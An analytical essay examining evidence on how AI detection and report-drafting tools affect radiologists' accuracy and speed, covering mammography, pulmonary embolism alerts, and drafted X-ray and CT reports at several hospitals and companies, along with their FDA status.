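### Cancers that readers found alone and then missed with AI

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a July 2026 pilot study by Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers interpreted 60 mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with commercial AI software. The software had missed 14 of the cancers. The median reader caught 71% of these (10 of 14) when reading alone and 39% (between five and six) with AI.

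The readers had therefore been able to find several cancers that they then missed with AI, much as Reader B missed the nodule. Eye tracking showed that they also fixated on these mammograms slightly less often with AI (0.44 times per second, compared with 0.47 alone), and that each fixation was slightly shorter. These differences are small, so reduced searching is unlikely to explain the whole loss.

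False alarms again did less harm. On 14 mammograms where the software had marked something in a woman without cancer, the share that readers correctly cleared surprisingly rose from 21% to 39%. One reason may be that the software showed low scores with its marks, which could reassure a reader who already suspected the same spot. Readers may also have become less inclined to recall women in general in the second session, which would also lower the number of cancers they caught. Their sensitivity on the 26 cancers that the software did mark would help distinguish this general change from the effect of the missing marks.

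The reported results combine all ten readers, so they don't show whether experience protected anyone. It might protect less than expected, because experienced readers have more findings to lose. A reader who would have missed a cancer anyway, like Reader C with the nodule, can't lose it through the AI. For example, if a draft omitted 100 findings, a junior might find 40 of them alone but overlook half of those when using the draft, a loss of 20. A senior might find 70 alone and overlook a quarter of those, a loss of 17 or 18. The senior would lose almost as many findings as the junior despite overlooking them at half the rate.

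### Clot alerts in daily practice

Readers in an experiment know that no patient depends on their answer. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, a working paper by Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), examines real reports from an American health system that introduced AI at eight sites between 2019 and 2022. It covers CT scans of patients with suspected pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung's arteries. If the software detected a clot, the radiologist saw an orange alert and a marked image. Otherwise, the radiologist saw only a grey indicator.

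On average, radiologists agreed with 84% of the software's positive results and 97% of its negative ones. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept negative results more readily, but the rarity of clots alone could produce most of the gap. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 scans have a clot, and that the software finds 88 of the clots and raises 20 false alarms. A radiologist who made no mistakes and never saw the software's results would agree with 88 of its 108 positive results (81%) and 880 of its 892 negative ones (99%).

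Radiologists' experience had no clear link with how often they agreed with the software. Those who had left medical school at least 21 years earlier agreed with 80.6% of its positive results, and those who had left 6 to 10 years earlier agreed with 87.2%. On scans that the software had cleared, the least experienced quarter of radiologists diagnosed a clot 4.4% of the time, compared with 1.4% for the third quarter. All of these differences could be due to chance.

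This comparison is only limited evidence against an effect of experience. The averages are noisy because they give every radiologist equal weight, including those who read few scans. Everyone in the comparison was also senior enough to sign reports, which leaves out the trainees who seemed most vulnerable in the mammography experiments. Most importantly, the researchers had no independent record of which scans showed clots, so they could not tell whether an experienced radiologist who rejected more alerts was resisting false alarms or ignoring real clots.

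Some radiologists rejected about half of the alerts and others accepted nearly all of them, for reasons other than experience. Those who looked at the marked image least often before signing (8% of alerts) and those who looked most often (45%) both agreed with the software about 81% of the time. Agreement in the group between them reached 91%. The researchers suggest that those who rarely looked skipped the alerts and relied on their own reading, while those who looked most often examined the alerts and found reasons to disagree.

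Radiologists agreed with the software more over time, rejecting about 30% of its positive results in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate levelled off. As in Hong's second study, this could reflect either better-judged trust or less careful checking. They diagnosed a clot on about 10% of scans both before and after the software arrived.

Follow-up scans give limited evidence of who was right. Judging from the published percentages, 26 patients had another scan within 30 days after a radiologist had rejected an alert. On that scan, the radiologist and the software agreed that eight of them had a clot. The radiologist may have been wrong to reject the first alert in those eight cases, or the clots may have formed since. Another 48 patients returned after a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the software had not flagged, and in 26 of these both then found none. The first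 diagnosis could still have been right, because treatment could have dissolved the clot.

Radiologists kept looking for clots after a negative AI result. The software hadn't flagged about 15% of the clots they reported on scans with AI results. But in all these patients, a doctor had ordered the scan to look for a clot, so a radiologist would search for one whatever the software showed.

### From a label to a full draft

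Reader B had no such prompt, because nobody had ordered the chest X-ray to look for a nodule. A draft covers many findings, most of them unrelated to the reason for the examination. Readers are probably less likely to notice an omission among those than a missed clot on a scan for clots or a missed cancer on a mammogram. The English mammography study may therefore understate the losses a draft could cause. It may also overstate them, because a quarter of its test cases were cancers that the software had missed, far more than readers would meet in practice.

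Experience should protect readers of drafted reports most against false findings and doubtful diagnoses. Song's experts were given a suggestion with an argument for it, and could notice when the argument didn't fit the images. Dratsch's experts could compare a suggested grade with a lesion they could see. When a draft omits a nodule, it makes no claim about the nodule to check, so a senior has to find it by searching the images, and the Aachen readers' eye movements suggest that a prefilled form can narrow where people look. Seniors will probably still restore more omitted findings than juniors because they find more abnormalities anyway, but there is little evidence that they are also less influenced by a draft's omissions.

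Drafts also change what happens when the reader does nothing. The Singapore residents had to decide to report a cancer that the software had flagged, and they often didn't. In a draft, the finding would already be in the text, and residents would have to delete it to leave it out. Readers would probably keep more of the AI's correct findings, which would help juniors most because they start with the most omissions. But the draft would also describe the rest of the breast as normal, and readers would have to overrule that to add a cancer the AI had missed.

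The balance between these effects depends on how much the AI misses. Suppose the Singapore software had written drafts, and readers had deleted 5% of the cancers the drafts reported and caught none of the cancers the software missed. Those readers would have missed 24 of every 100 cancers, compared with 43 for junior residents and 32 for consultants working without AI. They would also have let most of the software's false alarms through, wrongly reporting cancer in up to 9% of women without it, compared with 3–4% for the Singapore readers when they used AI.

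The result for omissions was favourable because FxMammo missed fewer cancers than the readers did alone. MAIRA-X's drafts omitted more findings than the radiologists' original reports did. Readers who accepted such drafts just as passively would miss findings they would have reported on their own.

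## Drafts in live hospital use

Northwestern Medicine, a hospital network in the Chicago area, tried AI drafts with radiologists who were reporting on real patients. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes five months of use, from November 2023 to April 2024. The network built its own drafting model, which covers X-rays of every part of the body.

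### How the draft reached the radiologist

After each X-ray, a server collected the images, the reason for the examination and the most recent earlier X-ray of the same body part. The model wrote a draft in about three seconds, so the draft was nearly always ready when the radiologist opened the examination. The radiologist could load the draft into the usual dictation software as a template and edit it, or ignore it and dictate as before.

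Only attending radiologists (qualified specialists) could see the drafts, so the study can't show how trainees would have used them. Huang and colleagues explain in their supplement that each radiologist had to attest that they had interpreted the images independently. Reader B would probably have signed that statement believing it was true.

The model worked with less detail than the radiologist. It received a single image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, with the earlier X-ray in the left half and the new one in the right. If the new examination had two views, the software fit both into the right half, so each was about 256 pixels wide. If such a view covered 40 centimetres across, a one-centimetre nodule would be about six pixels wide.

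In the median chest report, radiologists added, deleted or replaced 31 words for every 100 in the draft. For other parts of the body, they changed 63. These figures are hard to reconcile with Becker's Hospital Review's *How Northwestern Medicine spends 100 times less on AI*, which describes the reports as 95% complete. Many of the edits were probably stylistic, because the model wrote in one standard style for everyone during the study. The count of changed words doesn't show how often a radiologist restored a missing finding.

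### A saving of 29 seconds

The researchers took 11,980 X-rays, 82% of them of the chest, that radiologists had reported with drafts, and compared them with an equal number that the same radiologists had reported just before they started using the model. The mean reporting time fell by 15.5%, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds, though the 95% interval for the saving is wide, from about 8 to 51 seconds. That time starts when the radiologist opens the examination, so it includes looking at the images as well as dictating. Colleagues who didn't use drafts showed no change in speed, so a general change at the hospitals is an unlikely explanation.

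At the study's average times, a radiologist would finish about 18% more reports an hour. Publicity for the study gave larger numbers. Northwestern University's *New AI transforms radiology with speed, accuracy never seen before* (2025) claimed a productivity gain of up to 40%, which only some radiologists reached. In Freeman's *Generative AI speeds medical image analysis without impacting accuracy* (2025), Samir Abboud, a co-author of the study and Northwestern's chief of emergency radiology, said the model had doubled his and his colleagues' efficiency. According to the business newspaper Mint, his time for an X-ray report fell from as little as 75 seconds to about 45.

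Even the average saving is uncertain. Saving 29.4 seconds on each of 11,980 reports would total 98 hours, but the paper gives a total of just over 63 hours, or 19 seconds per report. The difference may come from the statistical adjustments used to calculate the 29.4-second figure.

The two sets of X-rays may also have differed in difficulty. The researchers took the earlier ones consecutively from each radiologist's work and matched them only by whether they showed the chest. The later set contained only X-rays for which a radiologist had chosen to load the draft. If radiologists skipped the draft when an image looked complicated, the later set would have been quicker to report and had fewer findings to miss.

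### Was quality maintained?

Huang and colleagues conclude that drafts saved time while maintaining clinical quality. Their first piece of evidence is that radiologists later attached correcting addenda to 17 of the reports written with drafts and 16 of those written without. But addenda record only the errors that someone discovers. If 4% of reports contain errors, as Brady estimates, each set would contain about 480 errors, and only about one in thirty would have led to an addendum. With so few addenda, the true addendum rate with drafts could be anywhere from about half to twice the rate without them.

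Northwestern has also used AI to look for findings that nobody followed up. Mint reports that a review of a million scans highlighted 70 that radiologists hadn't marked for further attention, and that doctors decided five of these needed more follow-up. Five in a million is far too low to be the omission rate, so the search presumably covered only a few kinds of finding or flagged only the clearest cases.

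The second piece of evidence, a blinded peer review, is stronger. Radiologists reviewed 400 chest reports and 400 others, half of each written with drafts. They didn't know which reports had used drafts or who had written them, and they never reviewed their own. They were told to interpret the images themselves before grading the report, with earlier X-rays available for comparison. A reviewer who did this could have caught Reader B's nodule. Neither clinical accuracy scores nor recorded omissions differed significantly between reports written with drafts and those written without them.

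The review could still have missed a real difference. The table shows the smallest rise in omissions that the review had an 80% chance of detecting with 400 reports in each group. That figure depends on how common omissions were without drafts, so the table covers several possible rates.

| Reports with an omission, without drafts | Rate with drafts that the review would probably have detected | Increase |
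|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.1% | Fourfold |
| 4% | 8.8% | More than double |
| 8% | 14.2% | 77% |
| 17.8% | 26% | 46% |

The 1% row could represent omissions that endanger patients. The 4% is Brady's figure for errors of all kinds. The 8% is the share of the Mayo Clinic's original reports that had an omission in the MAIRA-X study. The 17.8% is the share of ratings that recorded a missed finding in a radiologist's chest report, from a study in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*.

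In the MAIRA-X study, 12.7% of the unedited drafts had an omission. If Northwestern's radiologists had signed drafts with the same omission rate without looking at any images, the peer review would still have had about a 40% chance of finding no significant rise in omissions.

These calculations assume that reviewers judge every report correctly, but reviewers gave a report the same accuracy score only 61.4% of the time, so the review could probably have missed somewhat larger increases than calculated. The researchers had based the sample size on average ratings, not omissions. They would have needed about 3,200 reports in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in omissions from 8% to 10%.

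So the review makes a very large rise in omissions unlikely, but it can't show that quality stayed the same. Quality could equally have improved by an amount too small to detect.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the study was not randomised and call for experimental evidence. They also want longer follow-up, partly because the model's performance may drift. They note that they could not compare an edited draft with an independent report on the same X-ray. Having two radiologists read each image, one with the draft and one without, would help to show which omissions the draft caused.

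Huang and colleagues also disclose that eight of the 14 authors have patents at some stage of the application process and the senior author has patents licensed to Northwestern Medicine.

### Pneumothoraces that the drafts denied

For the last eleven weeks of the study, a program also searched every new draft for an unexpected pneumothorax (air outside the lung) that needed urgent attention. No clinician saw its alerts. The program excluded patients likely to have a known pneumothorax, such as those with a chest tube, and drafts that described the pneumothorax as minor or stable.

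The program screened 97,651 X-rays and flagged 78, of which 56 showed a pneumothorax according to the radiologist's final report. The researchers calculated sensitivity from a narrower group of 33 patients who had an unexpected pneumothorax that the radiologist had contacted their doctors about. The program had flagged 24 of them, a sensitivity of 72.7%, but with so few cases the 95% interval runs from about 56% to 85%. Specificity was 99.9%, but almost no X-ray showed the condition, and a program that never flagged anything would have reached 100%.

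The nine missed cases are the best evidence from Northwestern on what the drafts omitted. In eight of them, the radiologist had called the pneumothorax small, suspected or uncertain, while the draft stated that there was no significant pneumothorax. The radiologists had thought these findings important enough to contact the patients' doctors, though "no significant" might be a defensible description of a very small pneumothorax. A radiologist who started from one of these drafts would have had to reverse an explicit negative finding.

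The researchers identified all 33 cases from the radiologists' final reports, so, as at Northwell, they couldn't count cases that both the radiologist and the AI missed.

The drafts could also have helped some patients. The preliminary reading missed one patient's large pneumothorax, and the patient went home from the emergency department. The hospital called the patient back six hours later, after an attending radiologist reviewed the X-ray. Flags were ready a median of 24 seconds after the X-ray, while radiologists took a median of 24.5 minutes to contact the doctors.

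Urgent pneumothorax appears in about one in every 3,000 X-rays. The 11,980 reports written with drafts would have included about four cases, and the drafts would have missed about one of them. The 400 reports in the peer review that began as drafts probably included none. The researchers could measure how often drafts missed an urgent pneumothorax, but they had too few cases to determine whether radiologists who used those drafts missed it too. Freeman reports that the team is working to improve the model on subtle and rare findings.

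### Northwestern's CT results

*Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* (Carey, 2025) describes the group's next study, presented at a radiology conference in December 2025. The study included 52,230 CT scans, mostly of the brain, abdomen and pelvis. The researchers compared scans that radiologists reported using AI drafts between January and April 2025 to earlier scans reported by the same radiologists.

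They estimated that drafts saved 5.7 minutes per report, or nearly a quarter of the time, which implies that a report took roughly 24 minutes without a draft. They again found no difference in the rate of addenda. Carey mentions no blinded peer review, so the published evidence on missed findings is weaker for CT than for X-rays.

The radiologists may have saved those minutes by dictating less or by scrolling through the images less thoroughly. As in Hong's first study, the total time doesn't distinguish between the two.

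### Twelve seconds for a normal chest X-ray

*Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), a study from Changi General Hospital in Singapore, found a much larger reduction in reporting time. Eight radiologists with 9 to 24 years' experience reported 1,054 chest X-rays, first without AI and then, after a four-week break, with it. The median time per report fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds, and to 12 seconds for X-rays that the AI classed as normal.

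The drafts were simpler than Northwestern's. Software from the company Lunit checked each X-ray for ten findings and showed a tag for each one it detected, with a probability and a coloured map. The radiologist accepted or rejected each tag, and the reporting tool put the accepted findings into a structured template. Radiologists could add anything else as free text.

Reading time ran from opening the X-ray to finalising the report, so the 12 seconds included looking at the image, checking the template and signing. The hospital's image system timed the first, unaided session, and the AI platform timed the second. Most of the unaided medians and quartiles are whole minutes, which suggests that the hospital's system recorded times only to the minute. The published 73% saving is therefore less exact than it appears, but this doesn't affect the 12-second figure.

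Sridharan and colleagues also report that mean turnaround time fell from 876 to 82 minutes. This time was counted from the start of the radiologist's reporting session, so it mostly measured how long each X-ray waited in the queue. The researchers warn against treating it as the patient's waiting time. But the software moved likely emergencies forward, and in the AI session radiologists finished them well before the normal X-rays.

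The researchers did not assess accuracy, but they counted how often radiologists disagreed with the software. Radiologists removed at least one suggested finding from 492 reports (46.7%) and added a finding the software hadn't flagged to 33 (3.1%). The researchers interpreted this as evidence of vigilance.

The 492 reports show that radiologists checked the tags, but provide much less evidence that anyone searched for untagged findings. Radiologists had to decide on every finding the tool suggested, but could sign a report without considering a finding it had missed. The 33 additions would be a good result if the software had missed findings on 35 X-rays, but a poor one if it had missed them on 100.

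Each radiologist had reported the same X-rays with and without AI, so the researchers already had the data for the kind of check suggested above for the AI-REPORT trial. That check would catch omissions like Reader B's, which Northwestern's design could not catch.

### Does the remaining time allow an independent search?

The time a radiologist spends on a report includes searching the image, writing the text and other tasks, such as reading the patient's history. A draft should mainly shorten the writing. The total time limits how long the radiologist could have searched the image, but it doesn't show how long they actually searched.

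Radiologists at Northwestern still took an average of 160 seconds with drafts. That average caps their search time, but it leaves plenty of time for a full search, so we can learn little from it. They could have saved the 29 seconds by dictating less and looked at the images for as long as before.

In Singapore, the 12-second total tightly limits how long the radiologist could have searched the image. Suppose a radiologist working alone spends two minutes on a normal X-ray, including 10 seconds searching it. If the other tasks then took only two seconds, the total could fall to 12 seconds with the search almost intact. But if the search normally takes 30 seconds, it must have shrunk by at least 18 seconds.

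Other measurements suggest that 12 seconds is short but possible. The more experienced residents in Aachen looked at each chest X-ray for six to eight seconds, though they had just five findings to grade. In the 2023 study of reading times during ordinary work, radiologists took 14.8 seconds per chest X-ray without AI. An expert could search a single image and sign a ready-made normal report in 12 seconds. But 12 seconds is the median, and a quarter of the X-rays classed as normal took eight seconds or less. Because that time includes opening the image and signing the report, it leaves little for the search.

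The Singapore radiologists had also seen every image before and might have remembered some of them. A radiologist with a new patient would need longer to search as carefully. The researchers call this repeated reading artificial, and add that requiring everyone to use the tool may explain part of the time saved.

The short times are most worrying because they were for X-rays the software had classed as normal, which included any on which it had missed all the abnormalities. In an earlier test at the same hospital, its sensitivity ranged from 82% to 93% across the urgency categories. If 5% of the 415 X-rays classed as normal contained a missed finding, about 21 patients would have depended on a radiologist noticing it in a median of 12 seconds. The software also didn't check for broken ribs or other bone lesions, so it could class an X-ray as normal even if it showed one.

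Sridharan and colleagues suggest that a normal AI result supports the radiologist's own judgement and makes them readier to sign the report. This would save time safely when the software is right but would be over-reliance when it is wrong.

With AI, the radiologists spent longer on X-rays that had more findings. The median was 14 seconds when there were no findings, 45 seconds with one and 68 seconds with three or more. Without AI, the median was two minutes in every group. Some of the extra time must have gone on handling the tags, but the radiologists may also have looked harder where the software had found something.

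Chest specialists took a median of 25 seconds with AI, compared with 63 seconds for the radiologists outside chest and abdominal imaging. The specialists may need less time to search a chest X-ray properly, or they may sign more quickly when the AI agrees with them.

### Juniors who write and seniors who finalise

At Northwestern, the model wrote the first version of the report in place of a trainee. At two hospitals in Beijing, a junior radiologist still writes the report on a chest CT and a senior radiologist revises it, but both can see the output of software that detects lung nodules, measures them and writes text about them. Radiologists are meant to reach a diagnosis first and then check it against the AI.

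Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency in Chest Computed Tomography*, timed the juniors from loading the images to submitting the report. They used 185,044 CT reports from 2018 to 2022, all by the same 74 radiologists. To allow for other changes at the hospitals, they compared chest scans with scans of other parts of the body, where the AI played no role:

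effect of AI = (chest time after − chest time before) − (other time after − other time before)

Reporting times changed in opposite directions at the two hospitals. At Beijing Anzhen Hospital, the time for a chest report fell from 9.2 minutes to 8.5 in the first year and 6.6 in the second, while the time for other scans hardly changed. At Tsinghua Changgung Hospital, which had data only for the first year, the time for a chest report rose from 6.1 minutes to 7.2. The increase relative to other scans could be due to chance.

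The researchers suggest that radiologists need time to get used to the software, and that Anzhen's more senior team adapted faster. But they found no significant link between a radiologist's seniority and the effect of AI on drafting time. The hospitals also introduced different products more than two years apart, so experience is only one possible explanation.

The drafting times don't show whether the juniors missed fewer nodules. In *Enhancing Diagnostic Accuracy of Lung Nodules in Chest Computed Tomography*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) had already compared the juniors' and seniors' versions for 12,889 patients at the same hospitals, treating the senior's version as the reference standard. The published percentages can be converted into the seniors' corrections per 1,000 patients.

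| Per 1,000 patients | Anzhen, before AI | Anzhen, with AI | Changgung, before AI | Changgung, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final report mentions a nodule | 393 | 552 | 462 | 534 |
| Senior added a nodule the junior had missed | 33 | 28 | 51 | 60 |
| Senior removed a nodule the junior had reported | 14 | 44 | 16 | 17 |

Before Anzhen introduced the AI, most of the seniors' corrections added a missed nodule, as most of the seniors' edits did at Harborview. With the AI, most corrections removed a nodule that the senior didn't accept, and the number of corrections rose by about half. At Changgung, the seniors still mostly added missed nodules when the AI was used, and the increase in corrections could be due to chance.

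Juniors at Anzhen missed 8.4% of patients' nodules before AI and 5.2% with it. This may be a real improvement, but the seniors could also see the AI's output. Their reports could therefore share its errors, as the signed reports could in the Wuhan trial, so some of the extra patients with reported nodules may have had none, or only tiny marks that nobody would have mentioned before.

In the second year, Anzhen's juniors also reported nodules in 13.3% of patients whom the seniors considered free of them, up from 7.4% in the first year. The rate had fallen to 8.6% by the third year. The juniors' drafting time fell most in the second year, so they may have been copying the AI's suggestions with less checking. This is only a possibility, because the two studies used different samples.

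In the timing study, Liu and colleagues argue that the AI probably didn't create much extra work for seniors, because accuracy remained stable after senior review. This reasoning is weak because in the accuracy study the seniors' reports counted as correct by definition, and the seniors at Anzhen needed to make more corrections.

Neither study measured how long the seniors took. Anzhen's juniors saved more than two minutes per scan by the second year, but the seniors may have lost part of that saving to checking and deleting false nodules. This extra work could also leave the seniors less time to search for nodules that both the AI and the junior had missed.

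## Company studies of AI drafts in 2026

Radiology Partners, an American company with more than 4,000 radiologists in its network, uses AI drafts on a far larger scale than the hospitals in Chicago, Singapore and Beijing. Its subsidiary Mosaic Clinical Technologies reported in November 2026 that its models had drafted reports for nearly 8 million examinations by 22 October, about 6.3 million X-rays and 1.7 million CT scans. They averaged more than 37,000 a day. Radiologists use these drafts under a research protocol, and Mosaic hopes the results will help it get authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

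The models come from Cognita Imaging. Radiology Partners (2025) announced its acquisition of the company a year earlier, so one corporate group builds the models, supplies the radiologists who test them and publishes the results.

A week after giving the 8 million figure, Mosaic Clinical Technologies announced that radiologists were using different software, its reporting application, for more than 100,000 examinations a day, or 75% of the reports that Radiology Partners' clinical practices sign on a typical day. The application sorts dictated findings into a structured report and writes the impression. Only some of these reports start from a draft made from the images. If 100,000 reports are 75% of the daily total, the 37,000 image-based drafts are just over a quarter of that total.

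The application also adds a follow-up recommendation when a radiologist describes a finding such as a lung nodule. A patient whose nodule is missing from the report would not get that recommendation.

At 37,000 drafts a day, a change of one percentage point in the share of reports with an omission would affect 370 reports daily. Mosaic has published much more about what its drafts could add than about omissions in the signed reports.

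### What Mosaic's drafts could have added

Before deployment, Mosaic's researchers ran the models on 237,905 old examinations that radiologists had reported without AI, and compared the drafts with the original reports for 50 conditions. Panels of board-certified American radiologists then reviewed a random subset of the cases in which the draft, the report or both mentioned a finding, without knowing which source each finding came from.

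Mosaic gives the results as enhanced detection rates, the measure used at Northwell:

| Examinations | Number | Conditions | Average enhanced detection | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 71,707 | 35 | 40.9% | 5.2% to 109.6% |
| Chest X-ray | 100,000 | 10 | 43.4% | 12.7% to 57.5% |
| Bone, joint and abdominal X-ray | 66,198 | 5 | 23.9% | 6.8% to 45.8% |

The company's headline figure of "approximately 40%" seems to be an unweighted average over the 50 conditions, which comes to 39.7%. A condition that radiologists reported ten times would then count as much as one they reported thousands of times. The figure doesn't mean that radiologists would have reported 40% more findings in total.

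The rate for lung nodules and masses on chest X-rays was 57.5%. For every 100 that the radiologists reported, experts confirmed about 58 more that only the draft mentioned, so the radiologists had reported about 63% of the combined total. The highest rate for a CT condition was 109.6%, which means that the radiologists had reported fewer than half.

These shortfalls are large, and some may reflect what the panels counted. Mosaic describes its CT conditions as "broadly-defined". The rate for fractures on abdominal and pelvic CT was 68.1%, and if "fracture" included old, healed rib fractures, many radiologists would have left them out on purpose. Mosaic calls the additional findings clinically important, but an enhanced detection rate gives a tiny finding as much weight as a large one. Russo quotes the Northwell study's senior author as saying that many of the extra aneurysms were among the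 smallest.

The panels also reviewed findings that the radiologists had reported and the draft had missed. Mosaic's release doesn't give the number of these findings, which largely determines whether a draft would help. The invented example below compares two drafts with the same enhanced detection rate of 40%. In both, the reader overlooks 70% of the true findings the draft omits and wrongly deletes 5% of those it includes.

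| | More complete draft | Less complete draft |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reported by radiologists alone | 100 | 100 |
| Further findings that only the draft mentions | 40 | 40 |
| Radiologists' findings that the draft omits | 20 | 60 |
| Findings missing without the draft | 40 | 40 |
| Findings missing after the reader edits the draft | 20 | 46 |

The more complete draft halves the omissions, while the other adds six.

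Mosaic's error ratings suggest its chest X-ray drafts are closer to the first kind. Reviewers found no error in 91.2% of the drafts, compared with 83.0% of the original reports. A model that left out most of what radiologists reported could hardly reach that rate unless nearly all the X-rays were normal. On bone, joint and abdominal X-rays, 3.7% of drafts and 6.5% of the originals had a clinically significant error. For CT, Mosaic says only that the rates were "comparable to or lower than" those of the radiologists.

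None of these ratings separates missed findings from false ones. The release also leaves out how many of the drafts' extra findings the panels rejected, and an enhanced detection rate doesn't show that number.

Mosaic's chest X-ray ratings also differ from those for MAIRA-X, whose drafts passed review less often than the Mayo Clinic's original reports. The two sets of original reports were rated about equally, but Mosaic's drafts were rated much higher than MAIRA-X's. Mosaic may have a better model, or its reviewers may have judged drafts by different rules. In its release, Mosaic refers readers to two research papers on its page for the radiology conference RSNA 2026 but doesn't name a journal.

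### The drafts in use

Mosaic measured radiologists who used its drafts, but the results it published concern speed. The radiologists' efficiency rose by more than 27% on CT and by 31% on X-rays compared with their earlier work. The average included only those who had read at least 50 AI-drafted examinations, so it would leave out anyone who found the drafts slow and gave up sooner.

*Emerging Insights on Generative AI in Radiology, Clinical Governance and Post-Deployment Monitoring* (Hall, 2026) describes an interview in which Nina Kottler, Mosaic's chief medical AI officer, gave a lower figure for CT, 20%. She may have included radiologists with less practice, though her X-ray figure was about the same as the one in the release.

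The radiologists in the November study wrote their reports without the drafts, so its 40% is a potential gain in detection, like Northwell's 39%. Descriptions of the detection results sometimes make them sound like results from practice. In March 2026, AuntMinnie reported Mosaic's statement that radiologists using the chest X-ray model "achieved enhanced detection ranging from 16% to 65%" for certain findings.

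Jason Poff, who directs clinical AI at Mosaic, said that early monitoring after deployment had shown "encouraging quality results". The release gives no figures for these results and no results broken down by radiologists' experience.

### Reports signed with First Read

Aidoc, the company behind Northwell's aneurysm software, studied reports by radiologists who had used drafts from its product First Read. *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes a peer review of more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases, which Aidoc announced on 30 November. Independent subspecialist radiologists graded the reports on a scale adapted from RADPEER, without knowing which ones had involved First Read.

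| | CT, without | CT, with | Chest X-ray, without | Chest X-ray, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers agreed with the report | 94.5% | 97.0% | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| Clinically significant discrepancy | 4.4% | 2.4% | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| Discrepancies per 1,000 reports | 44 | 24 | 48 | 33 |

This design comes much closer to measuring the effect of a draft on patients. Reader B's report would count against First Read if the reviewer saw the nodule. Mosaic's comparison included no such reader because nobody had edited a draft. The rates without First Read look ordinary, given that Sun and colleagues put discrepancies at about 3–5% of routine readings.

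Aidoc's 45% is a fall in the share of reports with a significant discrepancy, while Mosaic's 40% is the number of extra findings as a percentage of those already reported. If a condition has an enhanced detection rate of 40%, radiologists missed at least 29% of its known cases. If 5% of scans showed that condition, those misses would affect only about 1.5% of all reports. Radiologists can therefore miss a large share of the cases of one condition and still have few reports with a discrepancy.

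### A 45% fall, in reports

The 45% reduction on CT comes from dividing the difference between the two rates by the rate without First Read:

(4.4 − 2.4) / 4.4 = 45%

For CT scans, the absolute difference is two percentage points, or 20 reports in 1,000, so radiologists would have to report an average of 50 scans with First Read to avoid one significant discrepancy. For chest X-rays, the 31% reduction is 15 reports in 1,000, or one in 67.

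The same 45% fall would mean much less if discrepancies were rarer. From a starting rate of 0.44%, it would avoid only two in 1,000 reports. The CT improvement also seems modest when measured by the share of reports without a significant discrepancy, which rose from 95.6% to 97.6%. But 20 in 1,000 is still a lot of patients. If Aidoc's result held in a network that reported 10,000 CT scans a day, the network would have 200 fewer significant discrepancies daily.

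The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the 20,000 cases were split evenly among the four groups, the 95% interval for the CT reduction would run from 1.3 to 2.7 percentage points. Accounting for radiologists who wrote many of the reports would widen it somewhat. Northwestern's peer review was too small to detect an effect of this size.

### Other explanations for the fall

The two groups of reports may have differed in more than the use of First Read. Suppose the drafts had no effect, and reviewers found significant discrepancies in 8% of complicated CT scans and 2% of simple ones. If 40% of the scans without First Read were complicated, their overall rate would be 4.4%. For the other group's rate to be 2.4%, only 7% of its scans could be complicated. A difference that large seems unlikely, but if 23% were complicated, that would explain half of Aidoc's result. This could happen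 if radiologists chose when to use First Read and avoided it on difficult scans, which random assignment would prevent.

The careful radiologists may also have adopted the drafts first. Comparing each radiologist's reports with and without First Read would help rule this out.

The rates combine omissions with other discrepancies, including false findings, so they don't measure how many missed findings First Read prevented. They are also net figures, so 20 fewer discrepancies per 1,000 CT reports could mean that drafts prevented 20 and caused none, or prevented 30 and caused 10. A hospital would want to know about the 10 caused by drafts, particularly if they were missed cancers.

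The combined rates also don't show which radiologists benefited. Suppose a quarter of them had significant discrepancies in 11% of their CT reports and the rest in 2.2%. If drafts lowered the first group's rate to 3% and did nothing for the others, the overall rate would fall from 4.4% to 2.4%, as Aidoc reported. It would also fall to 2.4% if every radiologist's rate dropped by 45%.

Aidoc calls the study preliminary in its announcement. It is still the most direct evidence so far that drafts might reduce serious errors in CT reports, though it comes from the product's maker. A full paper could resolve much of the uncertainty by reporting the method of assignment, the number of radiologists and separate counts of omissions.

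### Breakthrough designations and a European certificate

As of December 2026, the FDA had not authorised any of these American drafting products for sale. Three companies had a Breakthrough Device designation, which speeds up the FDA's review and gives the company priority with the agency. According to Aidoc (2026), the FDA grants it to technologies that could significantly advance the diagnosis of severe diseases and that address an unmet need. A company can receive the designation while its evidence is still preliminary.

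| Product | What it covers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cognita's chest X-ray model | Chest X-rays | US Breakthrough designation since March; investigational |
| Aidoc's First Read | Chest X-rays; designation for four life-threatening findings | US Breakthrough designation since June; investigational |
| Harrison.ai's Harrison.Rad 2 | Draft reports from current and earlier images and patient history | US Breakthrough designation; investigational |
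| a2z-Drafter | 182 findings on CT of the head, chest, abdomen and pelvis | Certified in the EU; not cleared in the US |

Cognita received the first FDA Breakthrough Device Designation for generative AI in radiology, according to Hall (2026), in *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation*. It covers only the chest X-ray model, but Mosaic's radiologists also use Cognita's drafts for CT and for X-rays of other parts of the body. The designation announced for First Read doesn't cover CT either, although Aidoc's larger reduction in discrepancies was on CT.

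There is less evidence for Harrison.ai's designation. *FDA Fast-Tracks AI Radiology Report Drafts* (Yesil, 2026), a short secondary account, reports that Harrison.Rad 2 received it and that the model identified 63% of the abnormalities that unaided radiologists missed. That percentage isn't comparable with Mosaic's 40%, which is a share of the findings that radiologists reported. Mall and colleagues had stated in July that no country had approved Harrison.ai's earlier drafting models.

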